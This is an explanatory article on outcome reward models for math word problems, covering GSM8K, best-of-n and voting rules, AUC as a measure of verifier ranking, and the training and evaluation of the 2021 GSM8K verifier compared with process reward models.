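# Outcome reward models for math reasoning and AUC as a measure of best-of-n selection

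## Sampled solutions, correctness scores and the ROC curve

An outcome reward model is a language model trained to score solutions to math problems for correctness, using labels that record only whether each final answer was right. It is mainly used to pick one solution from many that another language model has written for the same problem. The area under the ROC curve (AUC), a statistic long used in radar and medical testing, measures how well a score separates two groups. Here the groups are correct and wrong solutions, and AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen correct solution scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. Because picking the top-scored solution depends on ranking, AUC seems like a natural way to evaluate an outcome reward model.

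### One problem, many solutions

*Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 grade-school math word problems. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people. The batches make 96 cookies, so each person gets 6. Such problems suit experiments because a program can check the last number of any solution against the reference answer. A solution counts as correct if that number matches, even if the reasoning was wrong.

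The generator is the language model that writes the solutions. It draws each piece of text at random from a probability distribution, so n runs on the problem about Beth's cookies can give n different solutions. Some end in the correct answer, 6, while others might contain a mistake, such as counting each batch as one dozen cookies instead of two, which gives 48 cookies in total and an answer of 3. The generator's base accuracy on a problem, π, is the probability that one sampled solution is correct.

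Coverage is the chance that at least one of n samples is correct. For independent samples,

coverage = 1 − (1 − π)ⁿ,

so with π = 0.25 four samples give 0.68. Another name for it is pass@n. Nobody knows π exactly, so Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, draw a large number N of solutions, count the c correct ones and estimate

pass@n = 1 − C(N − c, n) / C(N, n),

where C(N, n) is the number of ways to choose n things out of N. The fraction is the chance that a random handful of n solutions from the pool contains no correct one. Averaging over 128 problems from MATH, a harder set than GSM8K, they found that the coverage of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, rose from 82.9% with 100 samples to 98.44% with 10,000.

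### Choosing without the answer key

Coverage assumes a reader who already has the answer key. Someone without the key has n solutions and must return one of them.

Majority voting needs nothing beyond the samples. If aᵢ is the final answer of solution i, it returns

argmax over a of Σᵢ 1[aᵢ = a],

where 1[·] is 1 if the statement in brackets holds and 0 otherwise. In words, it returns the answer that most solutions reach. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2022), in *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models*, introduced the method under the name self-consistency. Their hunch was that correct lines of reasoning, however different, tend to meet at the same answer, while mistakes scatter. With 40 samples per problem from Google's PaLM-540B, voting raised GSM8K accuracy to 74.4%, from 56.5% for a single solution that always takes the likeliest next word.

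Majority voting fails when the generator's most probable answer is wrong. As n grows, each answer's share of the votes approaches its probability under the generator, so the vote settles on the most probable answer. *Escape Sky-high Cost* (2024) derives this limit from the law of large numbers. If the most probable answer to the problem about Beth's cookies is 3, which is incorrect, a thousand more samples make the vote more likely to return 3.

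Getting past this takes a verifier, which is any model or procedure that gives a solution y to a problem x a score r(x, y) for correctness. Best-of-n returns the solution with the highest score:

ŷ = argmax over yᵢ of r(x, yᵢ).

*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) treats the scores of correct and wrong solutions to a problem as draws from two separate distributions. Best-of-n succeeds when the highest score belongs to a correct solution.

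Weighted voting combines the scores with the vote. It adds up the scores of all solutions that share a final answer and returns the answer with the largest sum:

argmax over a of Σ r(x, yᵢ), summing over the solutions i with aᵢ = a.

Suppose four solutions to Beth's problem end in 3, 3, 3 and 6, with scores 0.4, 0.4, 0.3 and 0.9. Majority voting returns 3, while best-of-4 returns 6 because that solution has the highest score. Weighted voting adds up the scores for each answer and returns 3, which has 1.1 to 0.9 for 6. Kim, Jang and colleagues (2026), in *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers*, report a real case in which a verifier gave its top score to the one correct solution among 16, but weighted voting rejected it because no other solution shared its answer. Weighted voting can also help. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato,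 Kushman and colleagues (2022) found that its error on GSM8K was about one percentage point lower than that of taking the top-scored solution.

*Diagnosing Sampled LLM Reasoning in Formal Geometry* (Yue and Qu, 2026) compares all the rules on the same frozen pool of 16 solutions to each of 441 hard geometry problems. A single sample was right 24.2% of the time, majority voting 33.6%, best-of-16 36.5% and weighted voting 38.0%. Coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct solution in the pool, was 68.9%, so even the best of these rules often missed a correct answer that was available. If π were 0.242 on every problem, 16 samples would cover almost 99% of them, but coverage was much lower because the generator seldom or never solves some problems.

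Drawing more samples does not necessarily help with selecting a correct solution. Brown and colleagues found that as coverage on MATH rose from 82.9% to 98.44%, the largest improvement in accuracy from voting or a reward model was from 40.50% to 41.41%.

### What a verifier adds

A verifier matters most on problems where the generator's most common answer is wrong. Korman (2026), in *Inverse Reasoning Models for Efficient Post-Training and Verification from Answer-Only Data*, separates these problems from the rest. The verifier is a second language model that computes how likely the reasoning is, given the problem and the answer it reached. It is trained by contrasting the generator's correct solutions with its wrong ones. Korman sampled 32 solutions per GSM8K problem and kept the 472 problems whose samples included both right and wrong answers.

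Correct solutions were in the minority on 141 of these problems. On those, best-of-32 with the verifier was right 38.3% of the time, majority voting 19.3% and a random pick 21.7%. Voting can still succeed here because a correct answer with under half the votes wins if the wrong votes are split among enough different answers. On the other 331 problems, voting was right 99.7% of the time and the verifier 92.7%. Compared with voting, the verifier gained about 27 problems in the first group and lost about 23 in the second, so the overall accuracies, 76.5% for the verifier and 75.4% for voting, are within noise of each other. On Countdown, a puzzle about reaching a target number from four given ones, Korman's verifier was far stronger, with 92.9% accuracy against 38.8% for voting where correct solutions were in the minority.

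The quality of the verifier determines how close best-of-n accuracy comes to coverage. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* (2026) tests this on 512 GSM8K questions with 32 samples each. With a perfect verifier, best-of-32 reached 77.2%, exactly the coverage of the samples. With random verdicts it reached 21.1%, no better than making no selection. A verifier that checked only the format of the answer reached 21.3%, even though format is weakly correlated with correctness.

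Most verifiers in this literature are language models trained on one of two kinds of label. An outcome reward model (ORM) learns from labels for the final answer alone, like the verifier that Cobbe and colleagues trained on a generator's own GSM8K solutions. Uesato and colleagues' ORM makes a prediction after every step, but all the steps in a solution share one label, which records whether the solution reached the reference answer. A process reward model (PRM) learns from a separate label for each step, which records whether the steps so far are correct. No program could check intermediate steps reliably, so Uesato and colleagues had human annotators mark the first major mistake in each solution.

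### The ROC curve and the area under it

A score becomes a yes-or-no verdict once someone picks a threshold and accepts every solution above it. The true positive rate T is the share of correct solutions that score above the threshold. The false positive rate F is the share of wrong solutions that do. As the threshold comes down from the top, more solutions of both kinds get in, and T and F climb from 0 to 1. The ROC curve plots T against F over all thresholds, so it is a function T(F), and its full name, receiver operating characteristic, goes back to wartime radar. AUC is the area beneath it:

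AUC = ∫₀¹ T(F) dF.

If a score contains no information about correctness, correct and wrong solutions pass any threshold at the same rate, so the ROC curve is the diagonal T = F and the area under it is 0.5. The area is 1 when the score ranks every correct solution above every wrong one.

For example, if three correct solutions score 0.9, 0.6 and 0.4, and three wrong ones score 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, there are nine pairs of one correct and one wrong solution. The solution at 0.9 outscores all three wrong ones, and those at 0.6 and 0.4 each outscore two. The correct solution therefore scores higher in 7 of the 9 pairs, which gives an AUC of about 0.78.

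For the curve, lower the threshold past one score at a time:

| Score just passed | Kind of solution | F | T |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | – | 0 | 0 |
| 0.9 | correct | 0 | 1/3 |
| 0.7 | wrong | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| 0.6 | correct | 1/3 | 2/3 |
| 0.4 | correct | 1/3 | 1 |
| 0.3 | wrong | 2/3 | 1 |
| 0.2 | wrong | 1 | 1 |

The points form a staircase that goes up by 1/3 at each correct solution and right by 1/3 at each wrong one, so only the wrong solutions add area under it. The wrong solution at 0.7 adds a strip of width 1/3 and height 1/3, which has area 1/9. The wrong solutions at 0.3 and 0.2 each add a strip of width 1/3 and height 1, which has area 3/9. The total is 7/9, the same as the pair count.

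This is no accident of the numbers. The height of the staircase at a given wrong solution is the share of correct solutions that have already come in, which is to say the share that outscore it. Averaging that share over the wrong solutions gives the area, and it also gives the fraction of pairs in which the correct solution scores higher. Modern Descartes' *Understanding the AUROC metric* (2019) gets to the same result from the other side, by going through a sorted list with a running counter and adding up the pairs in the wrong order. (AUROC is another abbreviation for the same quantity.) Ties count half, as in the formula that Kim and colleagues give,

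AUC = Pr[s⁺ > s⁻] + ½ Pr[s⁺ = s⁻],

with s⁺ the score of a random correct solution and s⁻ that of a random wrong one. On the plot, a tied pair enters at the same threshold and the curve moves diagonally, with half a rectangle below it.

Squaring every score gives the correct solutions 0.81, 0.36 and 0.16, and the wrong ones 0.49, 0.09 and 0.04. The order doesn't change, so the table has the same F and T in every row and the AUC is still 7/9. The same holds for any strictly increasing function. Yue and Qu rely on this when they rescale their verifier's probabilities for better calibration, meaning closer agreement with the actual frequency of correct solutions, without changing the ranking within each problem. Best-of-n also selects the same solution after such a change, but weighted voting may select a different answer because it adds the scores. In the four-solution example about Beth's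 cookies, squaring turns 1.1 against 0.9 into 0.41 against 0.81, and the weighted vote switches from 3 to 6.

### Order against thresholds

Classification accuracy, the more familiar measure of a verifier, is the fraction of solutions it classifies correctly when those scoring above a threshold, often 0.5, are accepted. For the six solutions, a threshold of 0.5 gives an accuracy of 4 out of 6, because the wrong solution scored at 0.7 passes and the correct one scored at 0.4 fails. A threshold of 0.35 gives 5 out of 6. Halving all the scores would leave the ranking and the top solution unchanged, but no solution would pass the 0.5 threshold, so accuracy would drop to 3 out of 6.

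*Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026), which is about translating problems into formal language, reports an AUC between 0.756 and 0.803 for a process reward model, depending on how its step scores were combined. At a threshold of 0.5, a process reward model found only 15.8% of the cases it was meant to detect.

Accuracy is also misleading when one class is rare. Modern Descartes gives the example of a disease that 1% of people carry. A test that detects every case but also flags 2% of healthy people is about 98% accurate, while a test that always comes back negative is 99% accurate. Similarly, if only 1% of the sampled solutions to a hard math problem are correct, a verifier that rejects all of them is 99% accurate, but it is useless for choosing a solution and its AUC is 0.5.

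Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring solution to each problem, so it uses no threshold. It works when correct solutions score above wrong ones within each problem. In *HSRM* (2026), a verifier trained on this ordering chose better among eight solutions per GSM8K problem than one trained to classify each solution separately. AUC and best-of-n accuracy both depend only on the order of the scores, which is the first reason to prefer AUC to accuracy at a threshold. Later sections test how far this argument holds.

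There are two reasons to doubt that AUC measures best-of-n selection well. First, *Which Signals of Code Correctness Survive Distribution Shift?* (2026) points out that when candidates from many problems are pooled, part of the AUC comes from ranking the problems, and best-of-n never compares solutions to different problems. Second, even within a single problem, AUC gives every pair the same weight, while best-of-n depends on which solution scores highest. In the six-solution example, swapping the scores 0.9 and 0.7 leaves accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 unchanged at 4 out of 6 and lowers AUC from 7/9 to 6/9, but best-of-6 then selects a wrong solution instead of a correct one.

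With many samples the effect can be large. *Prompt Dominance and Asymmetric Verifier Costs* also tests a verifier with a tenth of its verdicts flipped. If the flips are random, that verifier has T = 0.9, F = 0.1 and a high AUC of 0.90, yet best-of-32 accuracy fell from 77.2% to 53.1%. On a problem with one correct solution among 32, about three of the wrong ones also get a "correct" verdict, so a random choice among accepted solutions is right only about 27% of the time.

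## The 2021 GSM8K verifier and how it was trained

Outcome reward models for math date to 2021, when Cobbe and colleagues at OpenAI released GSM8K and a verifier for it. Nichols and colleagues had already used a trained model to rank sampled text in 2020, for collaborative storytelling, with human preferences as the training data. In 2021, Shen and colleagues trained a single model both to produce and to rank solutions to word problems. Cobbe and colleagues kept the generator and the verifier separate, and their solutions were in ordinary English instead of bare formulas.

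Cobbe et al. turned to ranking because fine-tuning alone improved accuracy too slowly. Fine-tuning means training an existing language model further on examples of the task, here the human-written solutions in GSM8K. They fine-tuned models from the GPT-3 family, the largest with 175 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model), and had each write one solution per test problem. Larger models did better, but a naive extrapolation suggested that reaching 80% accuracy would take a model with 10¹⁶ parameters, more than 50,000 times the size of the largest GPT-3. To reach the same accuracy, the 175B model would probably need at least a hundred times as much training data. They argued that a language model writes from left to right and has no way to take back a mistake, so an early one tends to ruin the whole solution. A verifier can't correct the mistake, but it can give a higher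 score to another sample that doesn't contain it.

### The problems

GSM8K problems take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic, and a bright middle-school student should be able to solve them all. Freelancers wrote the first thousand, and Surge AI, a data-labelling company, supplied the rest. GPT-3 drafted questions that the writers could use or ignore, and the team computed similarity scores between problems to stop people from reusing a template. Other workers then solved every problem again, and the team fixed or discarded problems whose answers disagreed. In a second check on a smaller subset, answers still disagreed on 1.7% of the problems. The public release has 7,473 training problems and 1,319 test problems, according to *GSM-SEM* (Singh, Tu and colleagues, 2026).

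The reference solutions spell out each step. When Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a 6-billion-parameter model to give only the final answer instead, its accuracy fell from 20.6% to 5.2%. They also marked the calculations in the training solutions with a notation. When the generator writes a calculation in that notation, a calculator fills in the result, which removes many of the arithmetic errors.

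### From generator to labelled solutions

The first step is to fine-tune the generator for two epochs (passes through the training data). The generator then produces 100 solutions to each of the 7,473 training problems, and a program labels each solution by comparing its final answer with the reference answer. This gives about 747,000 labels, and no human has to read the solutions. The verifier then trains on these labelled solutions for one epoch.

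Two epochs is very short compared with the 20 used for the fine-tuned models without a verifier. Cobbe and colleagues tracked a 6B model over 100 epochs, measuring how often a single solution to a test problem was right and how often at least one of 100 was, which is coverage at n = 100. Single-solution accuracy rose more or less throughout, but coverage peaked within the first few epochs and then fell sharply, because a model that sees the same solutions repeatedly becomes overconfident and its samples become more alike.

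A made-up case with two problems shows how single-sample accuracy can rise while coverage falls. Suppose that early in training π is 0.5 on one problem and 0.1 on the other. A single sample is right 30% of the time on average, and 100 samples almost certainly include a correct solution to each problem. After many more epochs, the generator always writes the same solution to each problem, and π is 1 on the first and 0 on the second. Average single-sample accuracy has risen to 50%, but coverage has fallen from nearly 100% to 50%. This is an improvement if only one solution is sampled, but best-of-100 can now solve only the first problem, whatever verifier is used, because every sample for the second is wrong.

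Training the generator for longer would probably also make the verifier's training data worse. The generator samples solutions to the same problems it was fine-tuned on, so once it has memorised them, it produces few wrong solutions for the verifier to learn from.

Some of the labels are wrong. Cobbe and colleagues acknowledge that some solutions reach the right answer by flawed reasoning. In the problem about Beth's cookies, a solution could add the four batches to the two dozen, get 6, and give that as the number of cookies each person eats. The reasoning makes no sense, but the solution would be labeled "correct". Uesato and colleagues later measured how common such solutions are. The reference answer can also be wrong. *GSM8K (Fixed)*, a corrected version of the training set, traces such errors by looking for problems that a strong math model fails unreasonably often. A wrong reference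 answer does more damage than a lucky solution, since every correct solution to that problem is labeled "wrong".

### One prediction after every token

The verifier is itself a language model, with a small addition that lets it output a number. Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each position the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary, and those scores determine the probabilities of the next token. Cobbe and colleagues reserved one special token for the verifier. If ℓₜ is the logit of that token after the model has read the first t tokens of the solution, the prediction of correctness at that point is

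vₜ = a·ℓₜ + b,

where a and b are two extra parameters that the training adjusts. All the other logits remain free for ordinary language modelling, that is, for predicting the next token.

Let z be the label of a sampled solution, 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if not. For a solution y of m tokens, the verifier's loss, the quantity that training makes small, is the squared error

L_ver = (1/m) Σₜ (vₜ − z)².

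Every token in the solution has the same target z, including the tokens of a perfectly good first step in a solution that goes wrong later. The language-modelling loss comes from the human-written solution y* to a training problem x, which has m* tokens:

L_LM = −(1/m*) Σₜ log p(y*ₜ | x, y*₁, …, y*ₜ₋₁).

The full loss is the plain sum, with equal weights:

L = L_ver + L_LM.

Cobbe and colleagues describe these losses in words, and averaging over the tokens is one way to write them as formulas. Neither loss counts the tokens of the problem. Training uses equal amounts of sampled and human-written solutions, and because there are 100 sampled solutions for every human-written one, each human-written solution appears 100 times.

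What should the prediction be halfway through a solution, when the final answer isn't there yet? Let pₜ be the probability that a solution with these first t tokens will end in the right answer. The expected squared error at that token is

pₜ(vₜ − 1)² + (1 − pₜ)vₜ² = (vₜ − pₜ)² + pₜ(1 − pₜ),

and it is smallest when vₜ = pₜ. An ideal verifier therefore estimates, after every token, the chance that the generator will still get there. Before the solution has begun, that chance is just the base accuracy π. If π is 0.25 on Beth's problem, the ideal prediction starts at 0.25, rises once the solution has correctly worked out 8 dozen cookies, and drops towards 0 if it has 4 dozen instead. In reinforcement learning this kind of running estimate is known as a value function. Cross-entropy, the usual loss for yes-or-no labels, has its minimum at the same place, which fits with the finding that using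 it instead of squared error made a negligible difference.

The prediction after the last token takes the whole solution into account, so it can serve as the score r(x, y) for best-of-n.

The verifier makes a prediction at every token, so Cobbe and colleagues could colour a solution's text by score to show how the estimate changes. They give five hand-picked examples from a 175B verifier. In a correct solution, the score starts out uncertain and climbs, which they attribute to the large share of wrong solutions in the training data. In another solution, which starts out correct, the score gradually falls and is very low after the solution gives someone's spending as $64 instead of 64 + 16 + 8 = $88. The verifier gives a low score to a solution with faulty reasoning and a correct final answer. This is an error according to the labels, though a reader would agree with the verifier. The verifier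 also mistakenly gives a high score to a solution that subtracts 400 from the price of the wrong jewel. Five examples can't show how often any of this happens, but the low score for faulty reasoning with a correct answer suggests that a verifier can learn something about reasoning that its labels don't directly record.

### Changing one part at a time

Cobbe and colleagues tested their design by changing one part of it and counting the test problems for which the verifier selected a correct solution. Because they used this count rather than AUC, their figures depend on both how well the verifier ranks solutions and how good the generator's solutions are, which matters for one of the comparisons below.

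A verifier that predicts only once, after the last token, is simpler than one that predicts after every token, and it learned faster at first. But it soon showed signs of overfitting, which means fitting the training examples in ways that don't carry over to new problems. The token-level verifier overtook it and was still improving late in training. The authors hypothesise that having to judge the reasoning throughout makes it harder for the verifier to rely on memorised final answers.

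The results with dropout support this. Dropout is a standard remedy for overfitting that switches off a random part of a network's internal signals during training (20% here), so that the network can't depend too heavily on any of them. It improved the solution-level verifier enough to bring it to about the level of the token-level one, which gained only slightly from dropout. So most of the advantage of predicting at every token seems to come from protection against overfitting, which dropout can also provide. GPT-3's original training hadn't used dropout, so the models needed an extra round of pretraining to adapt to it.

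Dropping the language-modelling loss made the verifier worse. Starting the verifier from the fine-tuned generator was slightly better than starting from the original GPT-3 model. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" gives the same explanation for both results: a model that has learned what the generator's solutions look like can better tell correct ones from incorrect ones.

Cobbe and colleagues also varied the sizes of the generator and the verifier separately. A large generator with a small verifier did significantly better than a small generator with a large verifier. They took the success of small verifiers as a hint that verifiers often rely on rather coarse heuristics instead of checking a solution thoroughly. This may well be right, but the comparison is weak evidence for it, because a bigger generator raises base accuracy and coverage, and so best-of-n accuracy, even if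 the verifier ranks no better. A test of whether the small verifier ranks solutions as well as the large one would have to give both the same solutions and compare their rankings, for example by AUC.

### How much the verifier gained

When trained on the full training set, a 6B generator with a 6B verifier choosing among 100 solutions slightly outperformed a fine-tuned 175B model writing one solution. Cobbe and colleagues describe this improvement as roughly equivalent to making the model 30 times larger. OpenAI reported in its summary that the new system was nearly twice as accurate as a fine-tuned GPT-3 model. A small sample of children aged 9 to 12 scored 60% on a test made from the dataset, and the system scored 55% on the same problems.

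The factor of 30 is a reduction in model size, not in computation per problem. If computation per token is proportional to the number of parameters, generating 100 solutions with a 6B model takes about 3.4 times as much computation as generating one with a 175B model, and reading them all with a second 6B model roughly doubles that. The result was still striking because it meant that a small model was already producing correct solutions to many problems it seemed unable to solve, and that the remaining task was to identify them.

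With small training sets, the verifier did no better than plain fine-tuning. Even a small set yields many sampled solutions, but they cover only a few problems, and all the correct solutions to one problem end in the same number. The easiest way to reduce the loss is to memorise that number and check whether the solution ends in it, which doesn't help on new problems. Cobbe and colleagues think that with little data this memorising happens before the verifier has learned anything general about correct reasoning. The 175B verifiers needed fewer training problems than the 6B ones to beat plain fine-tuning, though the 175B result comes from a single run, while the other results are averages of three.

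### Too many samples

Coverage can only go up as n grows, so a perfect verifier would always benefit from more samples. With the 6B verifier, accuracy improved up to 400 solutions per problem and then began to fall. Cobbe and colleagues suggest that a larger search eventually turns up "adversarial solutions that fool the verifier", meaning wrong solutions with very high scores. These solutions arise by accident and are rare, but taking the highest-scoring solution from a huge number of samples is a very effective way to find them.

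Some arithmetic shows how quickly this can become a problem. Suppose that one sample in 1,000 is a wrong solution that scores higher than any correct solution ever does. The chance that at least one such solution is among n samples is

1 − 0.999ⁿ,

which is about 10% for n = 100, 33% for n = 400 and 96% for n = 3,200. At n = 100 hardly anyone would notice the flaw, while at n = 3,200 it decides nearly every problem. Real scores aren't so clear-cut, because with more samples the best correct solution gets a higher score too, and whether accuracy falls depends on the ROC curve at its far left, where the false positive rate is tiny. An AUC of 0.95 could go with either outcome.

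The evidence for the peak comes only from 6B models, with verifiers that learned from 100 solutions per problem and then ranked up to 3,200. "Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems" doesn't separately test whether high-scoring wrong solutions caused the decline after the peak, although it's hard to see what else could have, since coverage doesn't fall as samples are added. The main results use 100 samples per problem, which gave most of the benefit with modest compute.

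They also found a partial remedy, which is to let several of the best solutions vote. Rank all n solutions by score, keep the top k, and return the answer that most of them reach:

argmax over a of Σ 1[aᵢ = a], summing over the k solutions with the highest scores.

If the k samples the verifier scores highest vote on the final answer, k = 1 is best-of-n and k = n is majority voting. The best k was between 3 and 5 with 100 samples and about 30 with 3,200, so the share of samples that voted fell from 3–5% to about 1%.

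For example, the four highest-scoring of 3,200 solutions to Beth's problem might all be wrong, with the answers 3, 3, 12 and 48. Best-of-3,200 would then return a wrong answer. But if 20 of the next 26 solutions give the correct answer, 6, a vote among the top 30 would return 6 by a wide margin. The vote fails if enough of the high-scoring solutions share the same wrong answer, for instance because they all misread the problem in the same way.

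Like best-of-n, and unlike weighted voting, the top-k vote depends only on the order of the scores.

### GSM8K scores in 2026

The estimate of 10¹⁶ parameters for 80% accuracy proved far too high. *No Second Run* (2026) reports 92.80% on GSM8K for a base model, not yet fine-tuned to follow instructions, with 30 billion parameters, of which only about 3 billion are active for any one token. *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?* (Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues, early 2025) put the leading models at around 95% and noted that some developers had stopped reporting GSM8K scores for new releases. *SEAL* (Chen, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats the test as saturated and lists eight strong models with scores between 96.0% and 97.8%. The differences between these scores mean very little. When a language model compared the eight models' solutions in pairs, the resulting ranking correlated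 at −0.57 with the ranking by GSM8K score.

Flaws in the test questions now limit what a score can show. Vendrow and colleagues gave 300 of the questions to several leading models and inspected every one that at least one model got wrong. They found 26 badly written questions and one wrong reference answer, or 9% of the sample, far above the 1.7% that Cobbe and colleagues had estimated. One of the bad questions describes ten stalls of cows but then divides new cows among "the twenty stalls". If the rest of the test is similar, a model that scores 97% must be matching the reference answer on many questions that have no clear answer. Sometimes it may read an ambiguous question the way its writer did.

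Memorisation is another possibility. Singh and colleagues rewrote GSM8K problems with new stories but the same calculations and answers, and accuracy fell by about 4 percentage points on average across 14 models. Part of the drop may be due to the selection of problems, since their procedure discards many of the rewritten problems on which three other models all agreed. While checking the rewritten problems, they also found some where the numbers had changed by mistake, making the old answer wrong. Models sometimes gave the old answer anyway, which is stronger evidence of memorisation. Memorisation would also inflate a verifier's measured performance, since a verifier that has memorised the reference answer can grade solutions without following the reasoning.

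A verifier can therefore improve accuracy on GSM8K only slightly when the generator is strong. If 97% of single solutions are correct, perfect selection can add at most 3 percentage points, and some of those depend on faulty questions. Experiments that compare verifiers on GSM8K need to either use a weaker generator, such as the one in the previous section that was right about 21% of the time, or keep only the problems that the generator sometimes gets right and sometimes gets wrong, as Korman did.

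## Final-answer labels compared with step labels

The 2021 GSM8K verifier gave a low score to one solution that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning, although the verifier's training labels counted such solutions as correct. To investigate this more systematically, Uesato and colleagues at DeepMind trained one reward model on final answers and another on human judgements of each step. They then checked both the answers and the reasoning of the solutions each model selected.

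### Two sets of labels for one solution

Suppose a solution to Beth's problem has three steps: four batches of two dozen make 8 dozen, 8 × 12 = 96 cookies, and 96 ÷ 16 = 8 cookies each. Only the division is wrong. The ORM's labels for the steps are 0, 0 and 0, because the final answer is wrong, while the PRM's are 1, 1 and 0. The labels also differ when a solution reaches the right answer by flawed reasoning, such as adding four batches to two dozen to get 6. The ORM's label for that step is 1, and the PRM's is 0.

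Annotators saw the problem and the reference solution, and marked the first major mistake in each solution. A step counted as a major mistake if it stated something incorrect or if the solver would have to undo it to reach the correct solution. Of 91 candidate annotators, 21 passed a qualifying test, and the team later discarded the work of four who often disagreed with the others. After the team also removed ambiguous problems, 1,560 solutions to 530 problems remained, with 9,856 step labels.

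To make the most of a small budget, they annotated three solutions per problem, and only for problems on which the generator's majority vote was wrong. The resulting dataset was small, so they initialized the PRM with the trained ORM's parameters. The experiment therefore compares an ORM with the same ORM after further training on step labels.

### Final-answer error and trace error

The generator, a 70-billion-parameter model fine-tuned on GSM8K's written solutions, produced 96 solutions per test problem. Each reward model selected an answer by weighted voting, then selected the highest-scoring solution with that answer. Majority voting selected a random solution from those with the most common answer.

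Among solutions with a correct final answer, trace error is the share in which annotators found at least one wrong step. It leaves out solutions with wrong answers because those can already be identified with an answer key. Uesato and colleagues estimated it from 200 correct-answer solutions per method, with two raters for each. The lower end of each range below counts only mistakes that both raters found, and the upper end counts those that either found.

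| Selection method | Final-answer error | Trace error | Range of trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Majority voting | 22.3% | 11.4% | 4.8–18.0% |
| ORM | 14.8% | 4.4% | 0.6–8.3% |
| PRM | 14.1% | 3.5% | 0.5–6.5% |

The PRM reaches the correct final answer on about nine more of the 1,319 test problems than the ORM. Its lead in trace error is much smaller than the disagreement between raters, who sometimes objected to trivial things. One rater marked a solution wrong because of a blank step, though the authors thought the solution was fine. Multiplying the success rates for final answers and traces gives the share of problems with a correct answer and no mistakes in the steps, which is about 69% for majority voting, 81% for the ORM and 83% for the PRM.

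It is surprising that the ORM reduced trace error at all, because its training labels don't distinguish solutions with sound reasoning from ones that reach the right answer by luck.

### What the ORM learned

Uesato and colleagues compared the ORM's predictions with both sets of labels on 162 annotated solutions, which had 913 steps. The predictions agreed with the step labels 85% of the time, but with the final-answer labels, which the ORM was trained on, only 77% of the time.

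Part of this gap would appear with any good ORM. In the three-step solution above, the first two steps are correct, and nothing in them shows that the division will go wrong. An ideal ORM estimates the chance of success after those steps. If the estimate is above one half, it counts as a prediction of "correct", which matches the step label and contradicts the final-answer label. The last step is a cleaner test because the two labels differ there only for lucky solutions. When Uesato and colleagues repeated the comparison on last steps alone, the ORM's predictions still matched the step labels more often. But the result depends on the lucky solutions among only 162 last steps, and there can't be many of those.

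Their explanation is that recognising a bad step is easier for an ORM than working out the answer internally and comparing it with the solution's. An experiment by Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Models for Multi-Domain Test-Time Scaling*, supports this. They kept the last step of each solution but replaced the earlier steps with ones from other solutions. An ORM that had only memorised the answers would have done about as well as before, but the ORMs did much worse, and the drop was larger for 7-billion-parameter models than for 1.5-billion-parameter ones.

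An ORM that reads every step can still fail to identify the wrong one. *Linking Process to Outcome* (2025) shows two solutions on which an ORM's scores varied from step to step with little relation to the actual mistakes. Two examples are weak evidence, especially in a paper that proposes a competing method, but Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) found the same weakness on a much larger scale in *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*. They tested a 72-billion-parameter ORM and a PRM of the same size on ProcessBench, where the task is to find the first wrong step or report that there is none. The ORM scored 38.9 out of 100 and the PRM 78.3. Yet when each model chose among eight solutions to each problem from seven benchmarks, average accuracy was 68.9% with the ORM and 69.3% with the PRM.

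Uesato and colleagues warn against generalising from the 85% and 77%. The result may depend on how hard it is to compute the answer without the written reasoning, and on how rarely wrong reasoning leads to the right answer in math. The generator also matters. When they trained one by rewarding only correct final answers, without GSM8K's written solutions, its trace error was 19.8% with majority voting and still 12.4% with ORM selection. One of its solutions stated that "there are 2 days in a day" but still reached the correct number of face masks for two days.

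### How often flawed reasoning reaches the right answer

Estimates of how often models reach correct answers through flawed reasoning vary widely. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (2026) reports that answer and reasoning very rarely disagreed for any of the models it tested on MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems. In *Right Is Not Enough* (2025), models reached 117 correct answers on 146 olympiad-level problems, but human checkers found sound reasoning behind only 49.6% of those answers.

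Problem difficulty explains some of this difference. Zhang and colleagues had people check solutions with correct final answers from four benchmarks, and flawed reasoning was more common on harder problems. The choice of judge also matters, since the MATH-500 result relies on a language model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, to find the flaws. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) found in *Examining False Positives under Inference Scaling for Mathematical Reasoning* that several language models, including GPT-4o, did this poorly compared with human annotators. Gemini 2.5 Pro is a later model and may well be better. Standards also differ, and Wang and colleagues count a solution as flawed if it skips essential steps, even if every step it states is true.

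The format of the answer can also hide mistakes. Some contest problems ask for m + n, where m/n is a fraction in lowest terms, so that the answer is a whole number. A solver who gets 3/8 when the correct fraction is 4/7 will still give the correct answer, 11.

Wang and colleagues used a 72-billion-parameter ORM to select among up to 256 solutions to problems from the AIME, a hard American math competition. Accuracy generally rose with more samples, whether judged by final answer or by human inspection, but the gap between the two measures persisted.

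### Harder problems and more step labels

Uesato and colleagues' reward models helped little outside grade-school math. On 633 pre-algebra problems from MATH, final-answer error was 67.6% with majority voting, 65.4% with the ORM and 67.7% with the PRM. In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on MATH itself, starting from GPT-4, and collected far more step labels.

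Their annotators labelled about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions to 12,000 problems. The PRM trained only on steps up to the first mistake. For a correct solution, its labels therefore gave the same information as an ORM's, that every step is right. For a wrong solution, they also showed where the first mistake was. A solution's PRM score was the product of the predicted probabilities that each step was correct.

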